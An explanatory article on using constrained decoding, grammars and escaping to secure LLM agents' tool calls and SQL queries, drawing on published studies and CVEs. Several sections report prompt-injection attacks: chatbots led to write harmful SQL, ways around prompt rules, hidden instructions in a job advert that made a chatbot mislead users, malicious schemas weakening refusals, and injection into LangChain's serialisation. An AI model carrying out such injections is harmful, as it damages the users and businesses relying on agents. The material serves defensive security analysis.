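Open-source engines accept many more schemas than the commercial services, but their output matches the accepted schema less often. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas, from function definitions to configuration files, and tested six engines on most of them. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted and how many led to output that passed a separate validator. The compliance rate is the share of accepted schemas that led to valid output, and it shows how far a developer can rely on an engine that has accepted a schema.

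| | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: compliance | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no mask | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

The hard schemas come from GitHub and have 100 to 500 fields each. OpenAI rejected 91% of them and produced a valid output for every one it accepted. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts, because Geng and colleagues stopped any generation after 40 seconds.

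XGrammar's main failure was allowing invalid output, which matters more for security than failing to compile a schema. On the official test suite for JSON Schema, which has 45 categories, XGrammar allowed at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, and XGrammar in three. When an engine skips a rule it can't handle, it no longer guarantees that the model's output will follow that rule. The output usually follows it anyway, so the developer may not notice the problem. The figures date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. The benchmark is also hosted by the Guidance project, whose engine came out best.

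Masking can make generation faster. When the grammar leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of the next required field, Guidance inserts the text without running the model. On the function-call schemas, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the model alone. Outlines first took 3.5 seconds to compile each schema, then 30.3 milliseconds per token.

Agents pose a harder problem because their tools change from one request to the next. Li and colleagues simulated 100 requests, each with tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same complete grammar, so an engine that stores only complete grammars had to compile each one from scratch. With 500 tools per request, however, about 96% of the grammars' smaller parts had appeared before. XGrammar-2 stores those parts and compiles the rest as the model writes. In a test on realistic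 tool calls, it compiled a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for XGrammar, and its total running time was within 6% of generation without any mask. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to leave enforcement off, at least for developers who run their own models.

### Does masking make answers worse?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether constrained decoding makes models less accurate. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reasoned worse when their reasoning had to fit a JSON schema. Kurt replied that the comparison used poor prompts and schemas. Geng and colleagues reran three of the disputed reasoning tasks on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, following Kurt's prompts and giving the model a field to reason in before its answer. With every constrained decoding engine they tested, the model was at least as accurate as it was without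 constraints. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that the mask itself is harmless. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and apply the mask only to the final answer. Let Y* be the correct answer, written as a sequence of T tokens, and let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at step *t* on the way to Y*. If the schema permits Y*, its probability under the mask is

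P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Each Zₜ is at most one, so this is at least as large as the original P(Y*). In the shop example, if a refund was the right answer, its probability rose from 0.30 to 0.60. If the right answer was to decline, the proof doesn't apply, because the schema excluded that answer and so reduced its probability from 0.50 to zero.

They also tested eleven open models. With the same prompt and required format, masking left accuracy unchanged or raised it by up to 17.4%. Changing the format affected accuracy much more than turning on the mask. On a puzzle about the last letters of names, one model scored 77% when it reasoned inside JSON, 87% when it reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer, and 90% when a mask was added to the extraction step.

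*ExtractBench* (2026) found that accuracy could fall when the researchers switched on the providers' structured output, even when the provider accepted the schema and the JSON was valid. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that enforcement helped weaker models, but the score of Hermes 4, a model with 405 billion parameters, fell from 92.5% to 35.0%.

A drop that large is compatible with the proof, because the proof treats the correct answer as a single sequence of tokens, and many answers can be written in several ways. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that wants to write "89,000" in a field for plain numbers. The mask blocks the comma, so the model might continue with one zero too many and end up with 890000. Nguyen and colleagues would count "89,000" as wrong even without masking, because it breaks the required format, but a person would count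 it as right and conclude that masking had made the answer wrong.

The two sides are mostly measuring different things. Nguyen and colleagues isolate the mask, while a developer who switches on a provider's feature may also change the prompt, the order of the fields and how much the model can reason. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues for measuring all of these together, since a product depends on the combination. The mask looks like a minor risk when the schema has a place for every reasonable answer and lets the model reason first. However, it doesn't ensure that the values are correct. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* produced passing JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

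### How masking distorts the model's choices

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park et al.) analyses another side effect of masking. The mask keeps any token that can lead to an allowed output, however unlikely the model is to reach one after that token.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example adapted from another paper. A grammar allows 17 strings of five binary digits: the 16 that start with 1, and 00000. Suppose the model considers all 32 five-digit strings equally likely. If a developer let it write freely and threw away every string outside the grammar, each allowed string would turn up 1/17 of the time. Constrained decoding instead masks any digit that can't lead to an allowed string. Both 0 and 1 are allowed as the first digit, so the model picks 0 half the time. It must then continue with zeros, so 00000 turns up half the time, and each of the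 other 16 strings has a probability of 1/32.

Park and colleagues observed the same thing in a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time without this grammar but only 30% of the time with it. The model often began with 0, which the grammar allowed, and the mask then forced it to finish with a string it would almost never have written.

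This is compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. In the small example, the string 11111 has a probability of 1/32 with or without the mask, so masking doesn't make it less likely. If the developer had discarded the invalid strings instead, its probability would have been 1/17. Masking is thus no worse than accepting whatever the model writes and failing when it doesn't parse, but it can be worse than retrying until the output parses. For a program that issues refunds, a failed parse may be better than a well-formed call to which the model assigned a very low probability, which masking can produce.

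An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to complete an allowed output. Nobody can compute that chance efficiently in general. Park and colleagues estimate it by generating many outputs and recording how much probability leads to disallowed ones. Their estimates converge on the right distribution, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that they can need thousands of samples before they start to converge. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model, once per grammar, to predict the chance from the parser's state. On grammars for SQL queries and bit operations, this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than plain masking did, on a standard measure of distance, and took at most 1.25 times as long. The method changes only the probabilities of tokens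 that the mask already allows, so the guarantee still holds.

Training the main model is another option. *GrammarRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to adapt models to a grammar in advance, which improved their masked output by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks.

### Trusting the schema's author

A schema determines the mask and also becomes part of the model's input. Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, and OpenAI recommends clear field names and descriptions because they improve the results. A field's description can therefore steer the model much like any other instruction in the prompt.

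Automatic escapers treat a template's fixed text as trusted because the developer wrote it, and constrained decoding has to treat the schema the same way. The software enforces a bad schema as strictly as a good one. If the shop's schema listed refund as the only action, the model would choose it with a probability of 1, however it interpreted the complaint. A malicious grammar can also weaken a model's refusals.

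This is simple enough while the shop writes its own schemas. If it adds a tool from another company, that company chooses which values the agent can use in calls to that tool, and writes some of the text the agent reads. The shop could also accidentally let a customer write part of the schema, for instance by building the list of allowed values from product names in the customer's email.

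## What carries over from escaping to constrained decoding

Escaping works without anyone having to judge whether a customer is honest, because an attacker's text has no more effect than anybody else's. Constrained decoding would offer developers of agents the same protection if three things were true:

1. A model's output does harm only when a program interprets it.
2. A grammar can exclude every dangerous form of output.
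3. The decoder cannot leave the grammar.

A program that receives only constrained output would then be safe, even if an attacker controls everything the model would write without the constraint.

### The published case

Von Hippel and Miyazono (2025) make the academic version of this argument in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*. LangSec, short for language-theoretic security, is the study of how attackers combine a program's bugs and over-powerful features until its input works like a programming language, which happens especially often in parsers. They argue that structured output and tool use are both LangSec problems. Developers tend to extend structured-output parsers whenever someone needs a new feature, and run them alongside the main application without isolation. Tools give a model access to the same databases and email systems that attackers have exploited for decades. They criticise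 database agents that run whatever SQL the model writes, instead of first making it conform to a "safe, predefined sublanguage".

Maitai, a company that hosts language models, analysed its customers' traffic at the authors' request. About 21.2% of requests involved structured output and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap. These figures show only that both features were common on that one service. The authors also surveyed five founders of startups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Four used structured output or a specialised output language, one had written a custom parser, and four had security concerns. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal.

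Von Hippel and Miyazono discuss constrained decoding alongside stricter type checks, formal proofs and isolated environments for tools, and don't claim that a grammar would be enough. They also want parsers that assume nothing about the text they receive. One of their example policies limits a weather tool to 100 queries per second. A grammar for a single call can't enforce this, because the limit depends on the other calls.

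*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) gives some support to the premise that harm depends on a program interpreting the output. It analyses eight kinds of web attack that can pass through a language model, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and concludes that the model usually doesn't create the weakness but carries the attacker's influence to a program that is already vulnerable.

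### A calculator that can only do arithmetic

*Prompt Fuzzing is Pointless*, an essay in an online newsletter, makes the bolder claim that a prompt can only influence a model, whereas a grammar can make it "incapable of misbehaving". Its example is a deliberately unsafe calculator tool by Garrett Galloway, which receives an expression such as 2+2 as a string and runs it as Python code with `eval`. In the demonstration, the tool receives a line of code instead of a sum and runs it.

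The essay's remedy is a grammar that allows only numbers, spaces, parentheses and the four arithmetic signs. No expression in this grammar can open a file or contact a server, because the functions that do so have letters in their names. The model can still write 2+3 when the user asked for 2+2, or cause an error by dividing by zero. But an attacker who controls the model can get nothing from the tool except arithmetic, so the essay is right about this case.

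The demonstration doesn't test constrained decoding, however. The malicious code comes from a fake server that imitates OpenAI's service, and whoever runs the server can ignore any grammar the client requests. The essay also advises developers to check the expression against the grammar in their own program before evaluating it, and this check would stop the attack.

The calculator is an easy case because every sentence of its language is harmless. In the shop, the program can read a refund of 500 as the developer intended and still lose money. If "interpret" means only "run as code", the refund shows that output can do harm without a program interpreting it. If the word also covers acting on an ordinary value, the premise is much more plausible, but the grammar then has to exclude every value that would be harmful to act on. It can't do that for the refund, because whether 500 is the right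 amount can depend on the customer.

### Three ways to query a database

Suppose the shop wants an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders. The developer could let the model write whole SQL queries, or only queries in a restricted sublanguage of SQL. The developer could also write the query in advance and let the model fill in one value:

```sql
SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders
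WHERE customer_id = :customer AND order_id = :order
```

The names after the colons are parameters. The program takes the customer's number from the shop's records, and the model supplies the order number.

| What the model writes | What the design excludes | What an attacker who steers the model can reach |
|---|---|---|
| a whole query | nothing | whatever the agent's database account may read or change |
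| a query in a sublanguage that can only read listed tables | changes to the data, and all other tables | any data that the sublanguage can express a query for |
| an order number in a fixed query | any change to the query | the result of the same query for another order number |

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, studied chatbots that write whole queries. They built a job-listing site with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and had full access to the database. They ran each of seven attacks 20 times on every version of the chatbot it applied to. The lowest success rate was 60%, and all the others were 100%. With the standard prompt of LangChain, a popular framework for such applications, the chatbot wrote any query a user asked for. Adding rules to the prompt stopped some attempts, but the researchers found ways around the rules.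 They then hired testers, who found similar vulnerabilities in all five existing applications they examined.

Those models are now old. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer ones in 2026 without success. In their own experiment, which used an agent that fetches web pages, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack, while all 40 direct attempts succeeded against Llama 3.3. But they didn't refine their attacks against the stronger models, and they warn that a model's resistance doesn't guarantee security.

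Escaping can't protect a query that the model writes in full. Pedro and colleagues rejected the usual tools for sanitising SQL because these tools work on values inserted into a developer's template, and a query written by the model has no template. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian similarly consider parameterised queries necessary for inserting values but insufficient when the model writes the structure of the query.

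A restricted sublanguage can stop many of these attacks. Pedro and colleagues wrote a filter that accepts only SELECT statements, which read data. The filter stopped the four attacks that changed the database, and it took 0.7 milliseconds per query on average. They also rewrote each query to read only the current user's rows, as a defence against two attacks that read other users' data.

Neither measure stopped the remaining attack, in which a job advert contained hidden instructions for the chatbot. The chatbot read the advert while answering other users and told them there were no jobs. Its query was an ordinary, permitted search, and the harm came from users believing the answer. The attack is a counterexample to the premise that output does harm only when a program interprets it.

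*Words Become SQL*, a follow-up article by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), reports that at least one of the existing applications banned write queries in its code, and that this blocked direct and indirect attempts to change its data. The article also lists three published vulnerabilities in frameworks that ran model-written SQL with little filtering, but notes that public reports of databases destroyed this way remain rare.

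### Rules that a grammar can't express

HeimdaLLM, which checks SQL written by language models, shows how much a restricted sublanguage needs besides a grammar. It parses the finished query, checks it and edits it, for example by limiting the number of rows and removing forbidden columns. The *SQL* page of its documentation describes a grammar and a second component that checks the parsed query. The grammar allows SELECT statements but not statements that delete or update data. It also excludes outer joins, a common way to combine two tables, because they can return rows that belong to other users.

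The second component enforces rules such as a required condition that limits the results to the customer's own rows. Even when that condition is present, an "or" elsewhere in the query can make it optional. HeimdaLLM therefore works down the tree of conditions and accepts the required one only if "and" connects it to everything above. It also looks for hidden columns in conditions and sort orders, since the results can reveal what those columns contain. Some dangers are outside the query, such as triggers, which are small programs in the database that run automatically when a query uses a table. According to the documentation, developers should look for these themselves.

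*GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) builds some of these limits into the mask. In one example, an analyst may only read data, and only from three tables that don't include the salaries table. The grammar for this role has no rule for deleting data, and the mask blocks any token that could lead only to "salaries" where a table name belongs. The model therefore can't write a query that deletes data or reads the salaries table, whatever the prompt contains.

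Rules about columns are harder to enforce this way. Suppose the shop's agent may read its suppliers' email addresses but not its customers'. A SQL query names its columns before its tables, and it can give a table a temporary name, as in this query:

```sql
SELECT c.email FROM customers c
```

When the model writes `c.email`, the text so far doesn't show which table `c` will stand for. Arjmandi states as a formal result that a mask applied from left to right with a context-free grammar can't enforce separate column rules for each table. GRID leaves these rules to a check on the finished query. If the check finds a violation, it can send a description of it back to the model for another attempt.

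If the model may use the full range of ordinary SQL, a grammar can't exclude every dangerous form of output. A developer could avoid this problem by restricting the model to a smaller language, for instance one that requires the full table name before every column, but each restriction also excludes queries that people have good reasons to write.

The fixed query is the extreme case of this because it gives the model no choice about structure. Pedro and colleagues put parameterised queries first in their advice to developers. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a similar approach for web requests, in which the model names an event and the application builds the address.

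The protection against SQL injection in this design comes from the parameterised query, a technique much older than language models. A grammar could also require the order number to be a letter, a hyphen and five digits. This would catch some mistakes, but nobody could alter the query even without the grammar. An attacker could make the model output another order number, but the customer number in the query limits the results to that customer's own orders.

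### Keeping a value or removing it

Escaping keeps the original value, so on the staff page the browser recovers the name O'Reilly & Sons from each of its three escaped versions. A grammar prevents the model from writing some values. If the shop allowed only letters and spaces in customer names, to keep quotation marks away from its database, the model couldn't write this name. It might write "OReilly Sons", which fits the grammar but matches no customer, and the program couldn't detect that the mask had changed the name.

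JSON is a partial exception. The grammar of a JSON string allows a quotation mark inside the string only if a backslash comes before it, so a mask makes the model escape the quotation mark correctly. This protects the JSON parser, but the parser then removes the backslash and passes the plain quotation mark to the next program, which needs its own protection.

Arjmandi found a legitimate value that GRID's grammar excluded. One test database had a column named `Official_ratings_(millions)`, but GRID's pattern for column names didn't permit parentheses. Partway through the name, the mask ruled out every token, and the model couldn't continue. Before generation starts, GRID now checks that all the names fit.

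A grammar can also stop an agent from calling tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that some models begin a tool call with a special tag, which a grammar for JSON answers forbids. *AGDecode* (2026), which enforces safety conditions while a model writes code, found that the model could easily write a simple check of an array instead of code that reads one of its elements.

Web frameworks sometimes remove values too, as when a filter replaces a dangerous link address, but they otherwise preserve text. A mask can only rule text out, so a shop that wants to accept every real customer's name has to allow apostrophes and ampersands in its grammar and then escape them safely.

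Constrained decoding sometimes needs escaping. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds parts of the grammar while the model is writing, using the names that exist at that point, such as the columns of a database. In one test, a small model that could write any column name invented a column name in each of its 90 queries. When the grammar listed only the real columns, the model could not invent any, but it could still pick the wrong one.

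These names need the same care as a customer's name on a web page, because a parser will read the finished grammar. Suppose the shop has a rule for short instructions about two products, kettles and toasters. In a grammar, a vertical bar means "or". If a program inserts the list of products without parentheses, the rule becomes:

```text
"return " "kettle" | "toaster" " today"
```

This allows "return kettle" and "toaster today", but neither of the intended instructions, "return kettle today" and "return toaster today". Zhang and colleagues prove that escaping each name and putting parentheses around the list prevents such errors. Let C be the set of names and A the escaped list in parentheses, and let α and β be the parts of the rule before and after it. Then

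L(αAβ) = L(α) · C · L(β),

where L gives the set of texts that a piece of grammar allows, and the dots mean joining texts end to end. The list therefore adds only the names themselves. This is what an escaping function guarantees for a web page. If the shop took product names from a customer's email, a strange name could no longer change the rest of the rule, but the customer would still be adding to what the model may write.

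### Which characters to distrust

An automatic escaper can also identify the untrusted characters, because they are the ones that fill the template's gaps. A model's output has no such division, since a customer's complaint can influence which action the agent chooses as well as the wording of the note.

Looking for copied text doesn't solve this. Pedro and colleagues got their chatbot to write a harmful query by asking in plain English, so the SQL commands came from the model. Under Ray and Ligatti's definition of code injection, those commands are not an attack if only copied characters count as untrusted. If all of the model's output counts as untrusted, every query it writes is an attack, including the ones the shop wants. Su and Wassermann's parse-tree test has the same difficulty, because applying it requires knowing which part of the query the user supplied.

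The closest equivalent to a template's fixed text is any part of the output where the grammar leaves only one option, such as the field names and brackets in the shop's call, which no complaint can change. The model chooses everything else, and an attacker may influence those choices. A customer's text in a web template normally ends up as a value in a structure that the developer has fixed, but in a tool call it can also affect which procedure the program runs.

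### Checking during generation or afterwards

A developer can apply the same grammar during generation or to the finished output. One version of the shop's agent might write its calls under a mask, while another writes freely and a parser in the shop's program rejects any call that doesn't fit the grammar. If the mask and the parser both work correctly, the same calls can reach the refund procedure in both versions, so an attacker with full control over the model has the same options in each.

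The mask mainly improves reliability, since the version without one will sometimes fail and have to try again. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) similarly argues for checking translated code during generation because errors found only at the end come too late to guide the model. Checking during generation improves the quality of the output but doesn't make the set of accepted outputs any safer.

The premise that the decoder can't leave the grammar also depends on correct software. Arjmandi proves it for GRID if the mask is exact and gives every forbidden token a probability of zero, since an unlikely token could still appear. An earlier version of GRID reused stored masks between databases, and a randomised test showed that this could apply one database's names to another. The proof by Zhang and colleagues also assumes that the decoding engine interprets the grammar as they do, which they tested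 but didn't prove. A separate check on the finished output can catch such mistakes.

A later check can also use information that isn't in the call. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests a guard that intercepts an agent's calls before they change anything and compares them with the account's permissions, the current state of the database and the results of earlier calls. When the researchers replayed 116 legitimate calls, 27 reached a guard, which blocked none of them. But the guard has no access to the conversation. In one example, a customer says she can't get into her inbox, so the agent should open a recovery ticket for staff to verify by hand. If the agent makes a different call instead, the guard can't detect the mistake, because the database doesn't record what she said.

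The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that the format, meaning and permissions of a call can fail independently. It lists constrained decoding as a way to make calls conform to a format, and treats enforcing permissions separately.

Masks can also hide signs of an attack. If an attacker gets an unmasked model to write a forbidden command, the check fails and the shop can record the attempt. A mask makes the model write something else. GRID logs every step in detail, including the token the model chose and how many tokens the mask blocked. The log shows what the model was allowed to write, but not what it would have written without the mask.

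A mask can add some security by protecting the parser. Von Hippel and Miyazono worry that attackers could make a model write malformed text that exploits a parser bug. A working mask prevents the model from writing such text, whereas a later check usually has to parse the text before rejecting it. The benefit is probably small for ordinary JSON, which has mature parsers, and larger for an unusual format whose parser a company wrote for itself.

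The shop would still need its own check, because it usually has no control over the provider's mask. The check can also use the same parser as the program that carries out the call, so both read the text the same way.

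## When the grammar and the consuming program disagree

Two programs can accept the same text as valid JSON and still get different values from it. A mask doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that the text belongs to the grammar's language. Preventing it requires stricter parsing. A mask also can't protect a value after the consuming program moves it from the JSON into another language, such as a web page's HTML, so the value needs to be escaped for that language.

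### What the JSON standard leaves open

JSON has a short grammar, defined in the current internet standard, RFC 8259, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017). The standard specifies which texts are valid but gives parsers some freedom in what they do with a valid text.

One gap is that the standard recommends, but doesn't require, that every name in an object be different. If a name appears twice, the standard calls the receiving software's behaviour "unpredictable". Many parsers keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return every pair. A call with two amounts could therefore lead to different refunds, depending on the parser.

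Large numbers can also cause a mismatch, because JSON doesn't limit the number of digits but a parser may limit the range and precision of the numbers it accepts. Most software stores numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion. Under the standard, parsers agree exactly on whole numbers from −(2⁵³ − 1) to 2⁵³ − 1, but they may round numbers outside that range. Seriot's survey on seriot.ch (2016) found that cJSON, a parser written in C, read 10000000000000000999 as 10000000000000002048. The shop's refunds are far too small for this to matter, but a shop with twenty-digit order numbers should send them as strings.

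The grammar allows strings to contain some escape sequences that don't correspond to any character. Depending on the parser, the program may receive an error, a question mark or the original sequence.

Parsers may also accept texts that aren't valid JSON, such as objects with comments or an extra comma at the end. *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a parallel standard from TC39, the committee behind JavaScript, describes the same format but advises programs not to accept anything outside it. RFC 8259 also lets parsers limit string length and nesting depth, and sets no minimum that every parser must support. Seriot points out that a parser that couldn't read strings longer than three characters would technically comply.

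The survey ran more than 300 test files through over 30 parsers, each set to be as strict as possible. No two parsers accepted and rejected the same files. When an object repeated a name with a different value, the parsers in Python, Go and JavaScript kept the last value, Apple's kept the first, and cJSON kept both.

### How often parsers disagree

Möller, Weißberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers*, automated the search for such cases. If p(x) is the data that parser p reads from a text x, then two parsers p and q disagree when there is a valid text x for which

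p(x) ≠ q(x).

Their tool generated texts for 24 hours and gave them to 22 popular parsers in five programming languages. Each parser wrote out what it had read, and the tool compared the results, ignoring differences that don't affect meaning, such as field order. The standard often gives no correct answer, so the tool used a majority vote among three of the parsers to decide whether a difference was real.

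The tool collected 29,266 texts that the parsers handled differently, and the researchers sorted the differences into eight classes. Of the 231 pairs of parsers, 202 differed in at least one class. Python's standard parser and the one in Chrome differed in three classes. Eight parsers written in C, C++ and Java agreed with one another throughout, and the parsers in Chrome and Firefox also agreed with each other.

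Many of these differences are minor, such as reading a whole number as a decimal. Möller and colleagues say it is hard to prove that a difference is harmless, because that depends on what the program does with the value. They found one serious flaw in frozen, a parser for small devices. Under certain conditions, the parser moved the contents of a nested object into the object around it.

Disagreement is dangerous when one program checks a text and another acts on it. The database CouchDB had such a flaw in 2017. Its JavaScript parser read an object as giving a user no special roles, while its Erlang parser read the same object as making the user an administrator. Attackers could use the difference to run code on the server.

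Constrained decoding can prevent some of these disagreements. If the engine makes the model write the shop's four fields in a fixed order, once each, the model can't repeat a name. Preventing repeats is harder when the schema lets the model choose the names, as in an object that lists products and their quantities, because a context-free grammar has no general way to compare each new name with all the earlier ones. Constrained decoding also has no effect on changes that another component makes after the model finishes writing.

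### Different arguments from the same schema

Programs can parse the same JSON identically and still interpret the schema differently. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) reports that 558 of 4,693 deployed tool schemas led to different arguments or verdicts across components, so a check on one component's interpretation may not cover the call that runs.

One cause is that JSON Schema has several versions. Draft 7 added the keywords `if` and `then`, which apply a rule conditionally. If the shop uses them to require an amount of 0 whenever the action is "close", a validator written for an earlier version ignores the keywords and accepts a call that closes a complaint with an amount of 35. A newer validator rejects the call, though both work as designed. A decoding engine that skips a keyword it can't handle creates the same mismatch.

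A schema can name the version of JSON Schema it uses, which helps if every program supports that version. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, now defaults to version 2020-12 when a schema doesn't name one.

When an optional field has a default, the program that checks a call and the function that runs it can use different arguments, even if every validator accepts the call. JSON Schema lets a developer record a default value for a field, but validators don't have to insert it when the field is missing. Suppose the shop adds an optional field, `refund_to`, with "store credit" as the default in the schema. The older refund function sends money to the customer's card unless the call specifies otherwise. If the model leaves the field out, a program that checks calls may insert the schema's default and approve 35 in store credit. If it then forwards the original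 text, the refund function pays 35 to the card.

Making every field compulsory, as OpenAI's strict mode does, doesn't always remove this ambiguity. The model writes `null` when it has no value to give, but gson, a Java parser from Google, by default drops `null` fields when it writes an object out again. If a program that uses gson passes the model's output to the refund function, the compulsory field disappears and the function uses its own default. Möller and colleagues warn that such a default may be insecure.

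Extra fields cause a similar problem. JSON Schema allows an object to contain fields that the schema doesn't declare, unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. One program may discard an extra field while another passes it to the tool. In the second case, a check that examines only the declared fields misses part of what the tool receives.

### Following the note onto the staff page

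The JSON parser is only the first program to read the shop's note. Suppose a customer complains that the "quiet" kettle rattles & leaks, and the agent copies these words into its call.

| Stage | The note at this stage |
|---|---|
| in the model's call | `The \"quiet\" kettle rattles & leaks` |
| after the JSON parser | `The "quiet" kettle rattles & leaks` |
| in the staff page's HTML | `The "quiet" kettle rattles &amp; leaks` |
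| on the screen | The "quiet" kettle rattles & leaks |

The schema covers only the call, so the mask keeps the quotation marks valid as JSON but leaves the ampersand alone, because an ampersand has no special meaning in JSON. The staff page's template has to escape the ampersand because only the template determines where the note appears in the HTML.

After the JSON parser has read the order number, the shop's program puts it into a database query and should send it as a parameter. Sending it as a parameter protects only the query. The database stores the value unchanged, so if the staff page later displays the order number, the template has to escape it as well.

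A value can also pass through several languages. Many web pages carry JSON inside a script, where the browser's HTML parser reads it before the JavaScript engine does. The HTML parser looks for the tag that ends the script and ignores JSON's quotation marks, but a JSON string may legally contain that tag. A call that satisfies its schema and that every JSON parser reads the same way can therefore still break the page if a program pastes it into a script without further escaping.

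### Why the decoder often can't escape for the final context

Perhaps the mask could make the model write the note as HTML-safe text. A grammar could forbid a plain ampersand and allow `&amp;`. The staff page could then insert the note unchanged.

This would work if the staff page were the note's only destination. But the shop might also quote the note in a plain-text email to the supplier, who would see "rattles &amp; leaks", or "rattles &amp;amp; leaks" if the program escaped it a second time. A staff page with automatic escaping would have the same problem, because it would escape the ampersand in `&amp;` again. The name O'Reilly & Sons had to be written differently in each of three places on one page, so no single version written by the model could have suited all three.

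The decoder also has little information about where a value will go. Its mask comes from the schema, which describes the note as a string and doesn't list the programs that will use it. In some templates, the output context depends on a condition that the program evaluates long after the model has finished. A developer may write a page next year that displays notes already in the database. When another company runs the tool, the shop may never find out what that company does with the value.

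Sometimes the developer knows which language a JSON string will contain, as with the calculator tool or a query that the model writes in full. A grammar can then cover that language as well as the JSON around it. But for an ordinary value such as the note, the program that builds the final text is much better placed to choose the escaping.

### When escapers misread the page

Escaping also depends on two programs parsing text the same way. Samuel and colleagues had to assume that browsers parse a template's fixed text as the team's grammar predicts. *Producing HTML using string templates has always been the wrong solution*, an essay on web programming, argues that developers shouldn't rely on this assumption.

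An escaper can interpret a page differently from the browser. For instance, it may recognise that a link's `href` attribute contains a web address and escape values there accordingly. But developers can also store addresses in attributes they invent, for a script to use later. The escaper can't recognise these as addresses, so it leaves out part of the escaping. The essay's main criticism is that the developer gets no warning, and may learn of the mistake only when someone finds or exploits the vulnerability.

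Go's template library has had several flaws of this kind. Since 2015, JavaScript has allowed strings written between backticks, called template literals, which can contain code. Go's library didn't recognise the backtick as a quotation mark, so a value inserted into a template literal could end the string early and add code, according to the Go Project's *Vulnerability Report* (2023). The project saw "no obviously safe way" to support such insertions, so it made the library reject any Go template that contained one. Developers could switch the old behaviour back on, with some added escaping, at their own risk.

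By 2026 the library was again escaping values inside template literals, and again making mistakes. NVD's *CVE-2026-32289 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that the library could track the context incorrectly when a template had several branches, and that it miscounted the curly brackets that mark code inside the literal.

Three more reports followed that year:

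- In May, OSV's *GO-2026-4980* (2026) described wrong escaping inside script tags with an empty `type` attribute. The essay had named script types as something that an escaper and a browser might interpret differently. The fix, recorded in the Go Project's *html/template* commit, makes the library treat such scripts as JavaScript.
- Also in May, the Go Project's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) explained that an earlier fix for addresses in `meta` tags had missed a variation in spacing.
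- In August, OSV's *GO-2026-6091* (2026) reported that the library could misjudge where a JavaScript regular expression, a pattern for searching text, came to an end.

Most templates probably contain none of these constructions, and each repair protects every application that installs the update, which is a large advantage over escaping by hand. But Go's mature, widely examined library was still misidentifying contexts 17 years after Google announced Auto-Escape. An engine that constrained a model to "safe HTML" would have to predict the browser's behaviour just as precisely.

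Mutation-based scripting exploits a disagreement between two parses of the same content by a browser. A filter checks the HTML and finds nothing dangerous. The browser parses it, repairing any errors, and a script then reads the result back as text and inserts it into the page again. The second parse can produce a different structure, with code where the filter found only text. This mainly threatens sites that let users supply some formatting, since their filters have to leave certain tags intact. JSON software can have a milder form of the problem. Möller and colleagues found that ccan, a C parser, wrote one control character in a form that it then rejected as input.

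### A missing escape in LangChain

LangChain, the framework behind some of the SQL chatbots described earlier, disclosed a serious flaw on 23 December 2025. The cause was an ordinary missing escape, although the data involved came from a model.

LangChain saved its objects as text in a JSON-like structure so that it could restore them later, and marked each one with a reserved field name, `lc`. When the loading function found this name, it rebuilt the corresponding LangChain object. But ordinary data could contain the same name, and the saving functions didn't escape it, so the loading function treated a user's data as a genuine LangChain object (OSV, *CVE-2025-68664*, 2025).

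GitHub's full advisory, *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), identifies certain fields of a model's response as the most common route for an attack. An attacker could use prompt injection to influence these fields, which some of LangChain's streaming functions would then save and reload automatically. In the worst case, this exposed secrets such as the application's passwords for other services. It could also create objects that contacted a server or changed files, but only objects from packages LangChain already trusted. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

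This could happen even when every JSON parser read the data correctly, because LangChain's notation for saved objects was a second language inside the JSON, and the reserved name had a special meaning only in that notation. A schema that allowed any object in a metadata field would have accepted the dangerous data. A stricter schema might have blocked it in the fields it covered, but the same functions also handled documents and user data that no model had written.

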